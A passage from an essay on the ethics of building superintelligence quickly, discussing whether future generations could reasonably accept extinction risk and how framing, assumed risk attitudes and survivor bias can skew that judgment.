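Fast development can pass several of these tests when the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, but that doesn't show that future people would accept it over a safer path. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, proposes that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk. By this standard, people in 2200 have a strong case against haste, as long as waiting makes AI safer. A patient who is dying now has a much weaker case, because a cure that comes twenty years late isn't a similar benefit to her.

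### How people get the answer they want

Whether future people could accept the risk depends on the alternative they are offered, so the choice of alternative can bias the test. Asking "Would you rather be born with superintelligence or without it?" leaves out the option of building it more carefully. That option is realistic enough that some of the people building AI want to keep it open. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Critics can bias the test in the same way by comparing haste with a slowdown in which no country breaks the agreement, every extra year makes AI safer and nobody dies waiting for its benefits.

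People can also assume that later generations share their own attitude to risk. In one version of Jones's model, changing only the assumed risk aversion moves the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 35% to 1.9%. Someone who enjoys gambling could therefore conclude that future people would accept a risk that a cautious person would expect them to reject. If future people will be rich and healthy even without superintelligence, they also have less reason to take this risk than a poor or sick person alive today, so we shouldn't assume that they would accept the same odds.

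Asking only the survivors is the most misleading method, because they might be glad of the gamble however bad the odds were. Kumar argues that later people should judge such a decision by what its makers could have expected it to mean for future people in general, not by how it turned out for themselves. A woman born after a lucky transition to advanced AI could be glad to be alive and still think that the people who took the risk were reckless.
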